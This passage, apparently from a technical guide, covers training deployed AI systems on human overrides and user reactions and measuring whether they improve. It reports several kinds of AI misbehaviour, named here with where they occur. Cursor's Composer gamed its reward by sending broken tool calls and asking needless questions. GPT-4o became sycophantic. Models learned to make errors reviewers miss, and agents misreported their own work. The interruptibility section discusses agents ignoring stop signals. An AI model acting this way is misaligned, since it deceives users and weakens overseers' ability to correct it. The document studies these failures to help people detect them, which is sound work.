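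The choice of training signal can also cause over-correction. When Airbnb trained a model on the drafts that employees clearly preferred, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but citations got worse, with overlap falling from 0.123 to 0.109. When it used only the preferred drafts that employees had also adopted, helpfulness was lower, at 0.718, but citation overlap rose to 0.137.

### Checks before release

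A fine-tuned model should go through the same regression tests as any other change, plus some checks of its own. The test cases should be more recent than the training cases. Airbnb trained on the oldest 90% of its data and tested on the newest 10%. This is closer to real use than a random split, which can put near-copies of training cases in the test set.

The team should also decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results, and include a limit on how much the update may worsen other behavior, as Zavattari and colleagues did with necessary questions. The shop might require the new version to decline nearly all late refund requests in the test, still grant nearly all timely ones, and do no worse than the old version on questions about delivery or repairs.

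One training run is not enough for a close decision. Phi-4's localised edit was required to reduce the burden by 50%. In three runs that differed only in their random choices, the reductions were 28%, 49.5% and 72%, so a team that ran it once could have concluded that the edit met the requirement or that it failed.

The old version should go through the same test software as the new one, and its results should match what people have already seen from it. Zavattari and colleagues found a fault in their test software this way. It failed to stop one model at the end of its reply, so the answer "d1" became "d1user" and counted as wrong. This made the unedited model look worse than it was, so every edit looked better by comparison.

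These tests use stored cases, so even if the results are good, the shop could give the new version only a small share of live drafts at first, with employees still checking each one. It should keep the old weights until the trial is over, because removing one bad lesson from a fine-tuned model is harder than deleting a rule.

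## Continuous training on users' reactions

Airbnb's pilot updated its models every few weeks, using cases that employees had annotated for the purpose. A company with millions of users can train much more often if it uses their ordinary reactions, such as accepting a suggestion or complaining about an answer. The usual method is reinforcement learning, and the score that the model learns from is called the reward. In live use, the company repeats one cycle:

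1. Release a version of the model.
2. Record what it does and how users react.
3. Turn each reaction into a reward, such as +1 for a draft that an employee sends unchanged and −1 for one that an employee deletes.
4. Adjust the weights so that actions with high rewards become more likely.
5. Test the new version.
6. Release it and start again.

A reward of −1 doesn't show what the reply should have been, so the model can find a better one only by trying a great many different replies and collecting rewards for them.

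### Cursor's code-completion model

Cursor, the company behind Bugbot, has described two systems of this kind. In August 2026, it announced that SpaceX had bought it (Cursor, 2026), and its product is now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

The older system, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a lot of data on which suggestions people accept.

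Unwanted suggestions distract programmers. A smarter model would make fewer of them but could not avoid them all, because the existing code isn't always enough to predict what the programmer will do next. In those cases the model should show nothing. GitHub's Copilot handled this with a separate filter, which scored each suggestion using 11 features and hid those that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted the model itself to learn when not to make a suggestion.

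Jackson and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance gets −0.15. Showing nothing gets 0, so the model maximizes its average reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. With a reward of a for acceptance and a penalty of b for rejection, the threshold is b/(a + b). If the refund shop wanted drafts only when employees were at least 80% likely to approve them, it could set a at 0.2 and b at 0.8. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

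The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the second figure is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. For example, programmers who used to accept 250 of every 1,000 suggestions and reject 750 would now see 790, accept 253 and reject 537. Nearly all the benefit would then come from the suggestions that the model no longer makes. Jackson and colleagues don't report how much of the accepted code programmers later deleted, so we can't tell from these figures whether the suggestions became better.

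### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. "Policy" is the technical term for the model's way of choosing actions. Let s be the situation, a the action, R the reward and π the model. The direction in which to move the weights is the average of

R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes action a more likely. An accepted suggestion has a positive reward and moves the weights in that direction, while a rejected one moves them the opposite way. The formula holds only if the average is over the current model's actions. Once an update changes the weights, all the stored reactions are responses to an earlier model's actions.

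Suppose a month of training has stopped the shop's assistant from promising late refunds but has also made its apologies curt. Training on reactions to last month's drafts would penalise the promises again but would not correct the apologies, because only reactions to the new drafts can show that they are curt. Training the model to imitate corrected replies is less affected by this problem, because a good reply written by a person is still a good reply after the model has changed.

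Fresh data requires frequent releases. Cursor needed between one and a half and two hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next step.

### Cursor's coding agent

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project. Developers usually train such agents in simulated programming environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that it is much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it. Zhou and colleagues also had trouble simulating people for TellOnce, where the simulated users often objected at the right moment but for the wrong reason. Training on real use avoids the need to simulate users.

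In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) from users' sessions with the current version. It converts the users' responses into rewards and uses them to update the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version on several evaluation sets, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing important has become worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can receive several versions in a day.

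Cursor measured the effect in A/B tests, which give different groups of users different versions. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The first two gains are small. If 100 of every 1,000 exchanges used to end in a dissatisfied message, a relative fall of 3.13% would leave about 97. Cursor doesn't report margins of error or how many cycles the gains took. Small gains could still add up if the cycle runs several times a day and later rounds improve the agent as much as earlier ones.

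Fresh data matters here too. Jackson and colleagues find that users' reactions are so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress, even when every reaction is to the current version. Reactions to older versions would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. At present, most users respond to an edit within an hour. But if an agent worked alone for six hours, a five-hour training cycle would replace that version before anyone had seen the result. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on such long tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge finished work.

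Data can also become outdated during simulated training. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure for Composer 2, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model's weights may change while a practice session is running. Waiting for every session to finish before updating them would be mathematically cleaner but would leave about half of the computing capacity idle, so the companies accept slightly outdated data in return for more training.

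The refund shop could not follow Cursor's training schedule. If its assistant writes 200 drafts a day, a large batch would take months to collect. Occasional fine-tuning on checked corrections would make better use of so few cases.

### Two ways the agent gamed its reward

Composer's training produced two cases of reward hacking, and in both the agent avoided a penalty by not doing the work.

The first problem involved **broken tool calls**, the fixed-format requests Composer writes to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid request. Discarded examples carried no penalty, so Composer learned to write invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail.

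Suppose a successful task scores 1 and a failed one scores −1. If the agent has a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken request scores 0. Training will favour the broken request whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Tab's reward has the same structure, with 0 for showing nothing, but Cursor chose that zero to make the model hold back, whereas Composer's zero was a side effect of cleaning the data.

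Discarding data biases the data that remain when the model's own behaviour determines which examples are discarded. It can also make the failure rate look lower. Suppose an agent fails 200 of 1,000 tasks, then learns to break its requests on 100 of those, so the records of those tasks are discarded. The training data now contains 100 failures in 900 tasks, and the failure rate has fallen from 20% to 11% although users have received no more help.

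The filters that Airbnb used before fine-tuning carry less of this risk, because a model can adapt to a filter over many rounds of training on fresh data but not during a single round on stored examples. Cursor solved the problem by keeping the broken requests and counting them as failures. A team that has to discard some data could at least count how many examples each filter removes and investigate if the number starts to rise.

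The second case involved **clarifying questions**. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask the user a question when an edit was risky. Cursor wants questions when a request is ambiguous, and any one of these might have looked sensible. But the reward never made it better to stop asking and start editing, so the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward, after which the share stabilised.

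### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model too eager to please, a behaviour researchers call **sycophancy**. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

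OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

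A new signal can have this effect even if the old one doesn't change. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 in users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 on the main signal and 0.9 in users' ratings.

| Weight of main signal | Weight of users' ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

With the second set of weights, training favours flattery even though the main signal still prefers honesty by the same margin.

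OpenAI published no experiment that separated the thumbs data from the other changes, so it is uncertain how much that data contributed to the sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company emphasized feedback and admitted that it had focused too much on short-term reactions. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong, according to a comment quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*. OpenAI still finds the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but this supports investigating thumbs-down ratings more than it supports rewarding thumbs-up ones.

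OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The results of its offline tests looked good, but none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' reactions were positive.

The A/B test was a weak check for sycophancy. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in training, so a model that had learned to please users would also do well on the test. Cursor's count of edits that stay in the code is harder to raise through flattery, because a programmer who likes a reply will still remove code that fails. After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when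 the A/B results look good.

### Avoiding error and avoiding notice

If a company penalises its model whenever a person intervenes, the model can raise its reward by making fewer errors or by making errors that people are less likely to notice.

The earlier formula for the override rate, ed + f(1 − e), shows the difficulty. In the opening example, 5% of the shop's drafts are wrong (e), employees catch 60% of those (d), and they override 2% of the correct ones (f). The table compares the results per 1,000 drafts for two ways training could change the assistant.

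| | Wrong drafts | Caught | Missed | All overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 30 | 20 | 49 |
| Half as many errors | 25 | 15 | 10 | 34 or 35 |
| Errors half as easy to catch | 50 | 15 | 35 | 34 |

The two changes earn almost the same reward, but one halves the number of errors that reach customers and the other increases it by 75%. For the same reason, a falling intervention rate is a misleading measure of progress on its own.

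This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Some of its wrong drafts will happen to be long and confident, or will leave out the purchase date that would have alerted the employee. If employees pass these more often than other wrong drafts, training makes them more common. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a related finding from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026): when a small training run put pressure on a model's written reasoning, the model wrote less about reward hacking but left a larger share of its reward hacks unmentioned.

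The shop could reduce the incentive by basing some of the reward on random audits, which would find a missing purchase date even when the draft sounded confident. It should keep some audits out of training so that it has an independent check if the model learns to satisfy the auditors.

### Learning that ignores interruptions

A more radical approach is to prevent interruptions from influencing what the system learns to value. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, worked out when this is possible. Their example is a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse, for a reward of 0.6, or do the more important job of fetching boxes from outside, for a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside to keep it dry, which earns it 0. This lowers the average reward for fetching to 0.5, less than the reward for sorting,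 so the robot learns to stay indoors, which its owners didn't intend.

Orseau and Armstrong treat the interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, which its designers impose from outside, and not as an event in the world that the robot should learn to expect. At each step,

probability of an action = θI · (its probability under the imposed behaviour) + (1 − θI) · (its probability under the agent's own behaviour)

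I is the chance that the situation calls for an interruption, for instance because someone pressed the stop button. θ is an upper limit on how reliably the agent obeys. An agent is **safely interruptible** if its own behaviour approaches what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, however often people have interrupted it before.

Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action from its immediate reward plus the value of what comes next. For that second part, Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, while Sarsa uses the value of the action actually taken, even if a person forced it on the agent. If carrying on outside is worth 1, a forced stop is worth 0 and half of the trips end in a stop, Q-learning values the next step at 1 and Sarsa at 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong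 prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa can be made safely interruptible with a small change, which is to replace the forced action in the calculation with one that the agent would have chosen itself.

The proofs rest on strong assumptions. The environment has a finite number of situations, and the agent can get from any of them to any other, which excludes irreversible accidents. The agent has to keep trying every action in every situation for ever, and the guarantee applies only in the limit. (Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that no computer could run.)

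The agent has to keep exploring, and if it always obeyed the stop button, it might never learn what happens after the point where people stop it. So θ, the probability that it obeys, has to start below 1 and rise towards it. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, θ after t steps is 1 − 1/log(t), and the agent would still ignore about 7% of stops after a million steps. Few operators would accept any ignored stops on a machine that can hurt someone. The designers can choose a schedule with fewer ignored stops, but the agent then explores less.

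The result also doesn't cover systems like Cursor's. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which include policy gradients, are easy to make safe. Q-learning can learn from actions that someone else chose, whereas Cursor's method depends on the current model's actions.

Their assumption that the reward is already correct matters even more. The warehouse robot loses nothing by ignoring the shutdown, because the shutdown contains no information about how valuable fetching is. But an override at the shop may be the only sign that the assistant has misread the refund policy, and an assistant that ignored every override would keep promising late refunds.

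The shop can still penalize the error rather than the intervention. A reviewer could confirm that the draft broke the policy and penalize that mistake, whether an employee caught it at the time or an audit found it later. An override because of a customer's special circumstances would carry no penalty, just as the robot should not be penalized for the rain. This requires a second check on each case, and it does not restore the mathematical guarantee.

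Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted cases is also likely to bias what the agent learns. For example, if someone stops a delivery robot whenever it is about to hit something, and the developers delete those trips, the remaining records of fast driving contain no near misses.

### How soon users expose the tricks

Cursor responds to these dangers by arguing that real users expose reward hacking sooner than simulations do. Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to the reward calculation may contain a flaw. But a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, and there may be nothing outside the test to show that the score is wrong. Users who need working code are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat becomes in effect a bug report.

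Another reason to distrust simulations is that a model can sometimes detect that it is in one and then tries tricks to get a better reward, as Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, reports in an interview with Sequoia Capital. Training on real work removes that particular opportunity.

The two Composer cases only partly support the argument. Cursor found and fixed both faults, but it credits its own monitoring, not users' complaints, with revealing the excess questions, and it does not explain how it found the broken requests. Jackson and colleagues also argue that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but in both cases the reward did not capture this.

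OpenAI's experience is evidence both for and against training on users' reactions. Within two days of the full release, real use had revealed a fault that OpenAI's stored tests had missed. But users in the earlier A/B test had liked the same model, and everyone on ChatGPT had received it by the time OpenAI understood the problem.

Training on users' reactions works better when users can recognise a bad result. A programmer often finds out within minutes that code doesn't run, though a security hole may stay hidden for years. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, so training on their approval would have rewarded the errors. Cursor's argument is strongest for software that people test as they work. It is much weaker for medical advice or tax returns, where a mistake may be discovered long after the model has trained on the user's satisfaction.

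## Measuring whether the same interventions are needed less often

After a tuning cycle, a company will want to know whether people now override the system less often. The software already counts overrides, so the company can check this without collecting more data. A lower override rate is not enough to show progress, though, because the rate can also fall while the system gets worse.

The earlier formula gives the override rate as ed + f(1 − e). In the refund shop's first example, 5% of drafts were wrong (e), and employees caught 60% of those (d) and overrode 2% of the correct ones (f). Suppose that in a second period 8% of drafts are wrong and employees catch 30% of them, while f stays at 2%.

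First period: 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 4.9%

Second period: 0.08 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.92 = 4.2%

| Per 1,000 drafts | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 50 | 80 |
| Wrong drafts caught | 30 | 24 |
| Wrong drafts sent to customers | 20 | 56 |
| Correct drafts overridden | 19 | 18 |
| All overrides | 49 | 42 |

A manager who sees only the last row would report 14% fewer overrides. Meanwhile, the number of wrong replies reaching customers has nearly tripled.

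### What moves the rate when the system stays the same

Reviewers catch less when they are tired. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers had to approve the actions of the company's coding agent. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check that it sells. Still, a drop of that size within one session would be larger than the effect of most improvements in a model.

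A shift toward **harder tasks** can hide an assistant's progress or make it seem to be getting worse. Suppose the shop's assistant gets 3% of simple questions and 15% of warranty disputes wrong. If disputes grow from 10% to 30% of its work, its error rate rises from 4.2% to 6.6% even though the assistant hasn't changed.

**Wider autonomy** removes opportunities to intervene. If the shop lets the assistant answer delivery questions without a check, overrides of those answers stop, whether or not the answers are right. In August 2026, Anthropic made its automatic check the default for Claude Code on individual and team plans. Users of those plans now see fewer requests they could refuse, so refusal counts from before and after the change can't be compared.

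**New staff** bring different habits, so hiring ten reviewers could change a company's override rate a good deal even if the work stays the same. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how much autonomy they gave coding agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%.

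### Published rates for coding agents

Coding agents have the best published figures on how often people intervene. All the rates in this table are for Claude Code.

| What people did | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a request to carry out an action | 3% of requests | Anthropic |
| Rejected a plan the agent proposed | 39% of plans | Anthropic |
| Interrupted the agent, after about 10 sessions' experience | 5% of turns | Anthropic |
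| Interrupted the agent, with much more experience | about 9% of turns | Anthropic |
| Interrupted the agent, open-source developers | 4.5% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |
| Objected in words afterwards, open-source developers | 45.7% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |

The "intervention rate" for the same product can thus range from 3% to 46%, depending on which action a company counts and what it divides by. Companies have to check that they calculated their rates the same way before comparing them with each other or across years.

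People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. As a company's staff gained experience, an unchanged agent would therefore appear to improve if the company counted refused actions, and to get worse if it counted interruptions.

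Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the product asks for approval until someone changes the setting. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

It is less clear whether experienced users keep watch. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without looking closely when the agent did ask. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way, such as running a privileged command. The figure for the others was 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. These findings are self-reported, but they fit Anthropic's picture in one respect, because the developers said they mostly intervened when the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) and less often because it was about to run a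 risky command (34%). A log of their interventions would contain a lot of information about misunderstandings and little about dangerous commands.

Data from Baumann and colleagues suggest that such logs can miss differences in code security. Developers objected after roughly 46% of turns whether they wrote the code together with the agent or left virtually all of it to the agent. Yet an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in the code left to the agent and 0.15 in the jointly written code. The two groups may have had different projects, but the rate of objections did not reflect the threefold difference in flaws. Developers also kept more of the agent's code when they left virtually all of the coding to it (65% of lines, against 56%), which Baumann and colleagues say could mean better code or less scrutiny.

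A fall in interventions is stronger evidence that fewer are needed when a second measure supports it. Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If employees had just stopped paying attention, the success rate should not have risen. This evidence is weaker because Claude itself judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded.

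An overall rate can also hide a change in the kinds of failure. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to find developers' objections in 20,574 coding sessions. Failures per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but in a growing share of them the agent broke an explicit instruction or misreported its own work, for instance by saying that a feature worked when it didn't. A user who believes such a report has no reason to object, so the logs probably undercount misreporting. They also leave out every fault that a developer fixed by hand without objecting.

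### More informative measures

These five measures cover different parts of the path from an intervention to a later version.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat-correction rate | Corrections for one known failure, divided by the cases in which that failure could have happened | Reviewers may have stopped noticing the failure |
| Audited error rate | Wrong outputs in a random sample that includes accepted ones, divided by the size of the sample | Auditors make mistakes too, and small samples prove little |
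| Held-out correction score | Share of corrected cases, kept away from whoever made the fix, that the new version gets right | Covers only failures that somebody caught |
| Time to fix | Time from the first intervention for a failure to the release of a version that no longer has it | Looks short if the team leaves out failures it never fixed |
| Decision share | Intervention records that led to a documented decision, divided by all intervention records | Staff can close records in bulk |

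The denominator matters most for the repeat-correction rate. Suppose that in October the shop gets 60 requests for late refunds and employees correct 18 of the drafts. The team releases a fix, and in November the shop gets 20 requests and employees correct six drafts. The number of corrections falls by two-thirds, but the rate stays at 30%, so the fix did nothing.

The calculation of time to fix has to include failures that are still open. If a team fixed three failures after 3, 5 and 8 days and two others are still open after 60, the average for the fixed ones is about five days. The median for all five is eight days, and it would be longer if a third failure were still open.

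*Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure, called correction lag, for systems that answer questions from a library of documents. It pairs this with the system's score on differently worded questions that call for the same correction. Storing corrections for the system to look up took effect almost at once and raised the average score by 9.7 points, while retraining took longer and raised it by 4.8. But a short lag helps only if the corrections are right. When the researchers corrupted the answers in half of them, the score on one of three question sets fell below its level before any expert feedback.

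A decision to change nothing should count towards the decision share as long as someone gives a reason, because many overrides are justified exceptions or reviewer mistakes. A high share doesn't account for interventions that nobody recorded, and only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they log or audit their agents' actions.

*OCRR* (2026) argues for evaluating systems by how well they recover after a correction. According to the paper, a model that is 95% accurate but can't incorporate corrections is worse in practice than one that is 90% accurate and can. That holds only where the same mistakes recur, because if each mistake is new, the 90% model makes twice as many.

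### How large an audit has to be

Of the five measures, only the random audit estimates e, the share of outputs that are wrong, without relying on the reviewers, but it takes more checking than most teams expect.

Suppose the shop wants to find out whether its error rate has fallen from 5% to 3%. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With p₁ and p₂ for the two error rates, the number of drafts to check in each period is

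n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. So

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0291) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,500

To have a good chance of detecting the improvement, the shop would need to check about 1,500 random drafts before the change and 1,500 after it. It should expect to find about 75 errors before and 45 after. At three minutes a draft, the checking would take 75 hours per period. With only 200 drafts per period, the shop would expect ten errors before and six after, and would have roughly a one-in-six chance of detecting the improvement.

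Smaller changes take far more drafts to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates. Detecting a fall from 5% to 4% takes about 6,700 drafts per period. The shop also needs more drafts if its auditors miss errors. If they miss a third of them, a fall from 5% to 3% shows up as a fall from 3.3% to 2%, which takes about 2,300 drafts per period to detect. The formula also assumes that the drafts are independent, so the shop needs more of them if many come from the same few customers.

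An easier check is to plant known errors, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, and count how many the reviewers catch. This measures d directly. In the two-period example, 100 planted drafts per period would have been enough to show that the catch rate had fallen from 60% to 30%, and the manager would have known not to trust the lower override rate. The software has to stop any planted draft that an employee approves. The result applies only to errors like the planted ones.

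### Separating training cases from test cases

A new version will almost certainly pass a test on the corrections it was trained on, because the answers were in its training data. A company with a few hundred corrections will be tempted to use all of them for both training and testing. The shop's assistant could then pass by learning only to refuse refunds on $80 headphones.

The shop therefore has to keep some corrections out of the fix. It should split its corrections by customer, case family and time, so that near-copies don't end up both in the fix and in the held-out set.

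**By customer** means that all of one customer's cases go to the same side. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested the equivalent for a system that answers questions about a table of 159 cancer trial records. The system learned from corrections on 299 questions, and its score on 1,201 other questions rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. But both sets of questions concerned the same trials, so the system might have memorised facts about them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with corrections from only half of the trials, the share of correct values on the other half still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the system had learned rules that carried over to other trials. The corrections came from an answer key, whereas real experts would have made some mistakes.

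Cases from one source also tend to fail together. In Tang and colleagues' data, 51.9% of sessions contained a failure if the previous session in the same project had contained one, compared with 33.6% otherwise.

Measuring **by case family** means grouping the variants of each problem into a family, and leaving some families out of training to see whether the fix has harmed them. In Roy Choudhury and colleagues' test, the score on questions about one class of cancer drugs fell from 100% to 5.9% because the system applied a rule it had learned for a related type of question. Only 17 of the 1,201 questions were in that family, so the drop barely changed the overall score. The shop should look at its results for late refunds, timely refunds and repairs separately.

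**By time** means training on older cases and testing on newer ones, as Airbnb did. *A/B Agent* (2026) applies the same principle to software that proposes product changes, giving it only experience from before the experiment it is trying to predict. The rules can clash, for example when the same customer wrote in March and again in October. The simplest solution is to drop one of the two cases.

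A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse, because each time a team looks at the results and revises its fix, the held-out cases influence the new version a little more. One remedy is to let outsiders keep the cases. When the safety company Apollo Research looked for attacks that Claude Code's automatic check would miss, it gave Anthropic some of them and kept others back. After Anthropic improved the check, Apollo tested it on the attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. The improved check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

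### Comparing versions by replay

In a replay, the new version answers old inputs, and reviewers or a grading model compare its answers with the old version's. Both versions get the same inputs, so a difference between their answers can't be due to harder tasks or the time of year.

But if the shop replays only drafts that employees corrected, the comparison unfairly favors the new version, because the old version failed every one of those cases. A model's output varies from run to run, so the old version might get some of them right on a second attempt. If it would get 40 of 100 right, a new version that also gets 40 right is no better, although it seems to have fixed 40 failures. The shop should run the old version again alongside the new one.

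Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared two ways of choosing inputs for testing new models at OpenAI. For the first, they took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply, to estimate how common various kinds of bad behaviour would be after release. For the second, they used prompts that had produced bad behaviour in the past, which are much like an archive of corrections. In 13 cases, a behaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. The random sample correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the past failures did so in seven, about what chance would give. Old failures are useful as regression tests, but they are a poor guide to how often a new version will fail in general.

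Replay had large errors of its own. One behaviour, in which the model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search, was 21 times as common after release as predicted. Most of the largest errors arose because the test environment didn't match the real one. Overall, replay did no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that nothing would change, but it did do better for behaviours that changed a lot. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that replay can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

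Replay also lets the shop do a smaller audit. Suppose the new version corrects 2.5% of the drafts and introduces errors in another 0.5%, so that errors fall from 5% to 3%. Because both versions answer the same messages, about 590 messages are enough, which means checking about 1,200 drafts instead of 3,000. But a replay can't show how customers or employees would have reacted to the new drafts.

### Comparing versions by randomised release

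A randomised release can show those reactions. The shop's software sends each new customer at random to the old or the new version, and the same employees check both kinds of draft without knowing which is which. Employees' tiredness or a rush of difficult cases then affects both versions about equally. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), a paper on testing conversational AI, calls such experiments the standard for deciding whether a change increases users' engagement. But they use up traffic and take days, so the paper recommends checking how well stored tests predicted earlier live results, then using those tests to choose what to try live.

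Employees may catch fewer of the new version's errors because its drafts are more polished. Randomising doesn't fix this, so the shop still has to audit a random sample of drafts from each version. It also has to keep each version's stored rules separate during the trial, or a correction to one version will change the other. At 200 drafts a day, split equally, collecting 1,500 drafts from each version would take 15 working days.

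## Retention periods, privacy and the rules on override records

Replays and held-out tests need old cases, but by the time a team wants to run these tests, the company may have deleted the cases or may not have permission to use them. Laws and contracts determine much of what a company can keep and how it can use it. Most record-keeping rules exist so that someone can later check what happened, and a record that is adequate for that may be of little use for improving the system.

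### An audit log and a learning set

An **audit log** records what the system and the people around it did, while a **learning set** holds the cases that developers turn into tests, rules or training examples.

| | Audit log | Learning set |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | All of them, including the uneventful ones | A selection that someone has checked |
| Changes | Nobody may alter an entry | Developers correct labels and remove duplicates |
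| Names | Often necessary, for example to show who refused a refund | Rarely necessary |
| Readers | Auditors, regulators, managers | Engineers and model trainers |
| Retention | A period set by law, contract or policy | As long as the case is still a valid example |

Suppose the employee in the refund case misread the purchase date, deleted a correct draft and refused a refund the customer was owed. The audit log must keep a record of this because the customer may complain, but the learning set should contain the correct answer. A company that trains directly on its audit log will train on its reviewers' mistakes, and editing the log to improve the training data destroys the evidence of those mistakes.

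Even if the shop keeps the log, someone still has to find the overrides, confirm them and work out their causes to build the learning set. At 200 drafts a day and an override rate of 4.9%, the log gains about ten overrides and 190 accepted drafts a day.

A small company that doesn't want to run two databases could use one, as long as developers work on copies and can't change the original entries.

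### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or lending decisions. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model is a deployer. The refund assistant is almost certainly not high-risk, so the duties below would apply to the bank and its supplier but not to the shop.

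Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. It does not require anyone to record an override or the reason for it.

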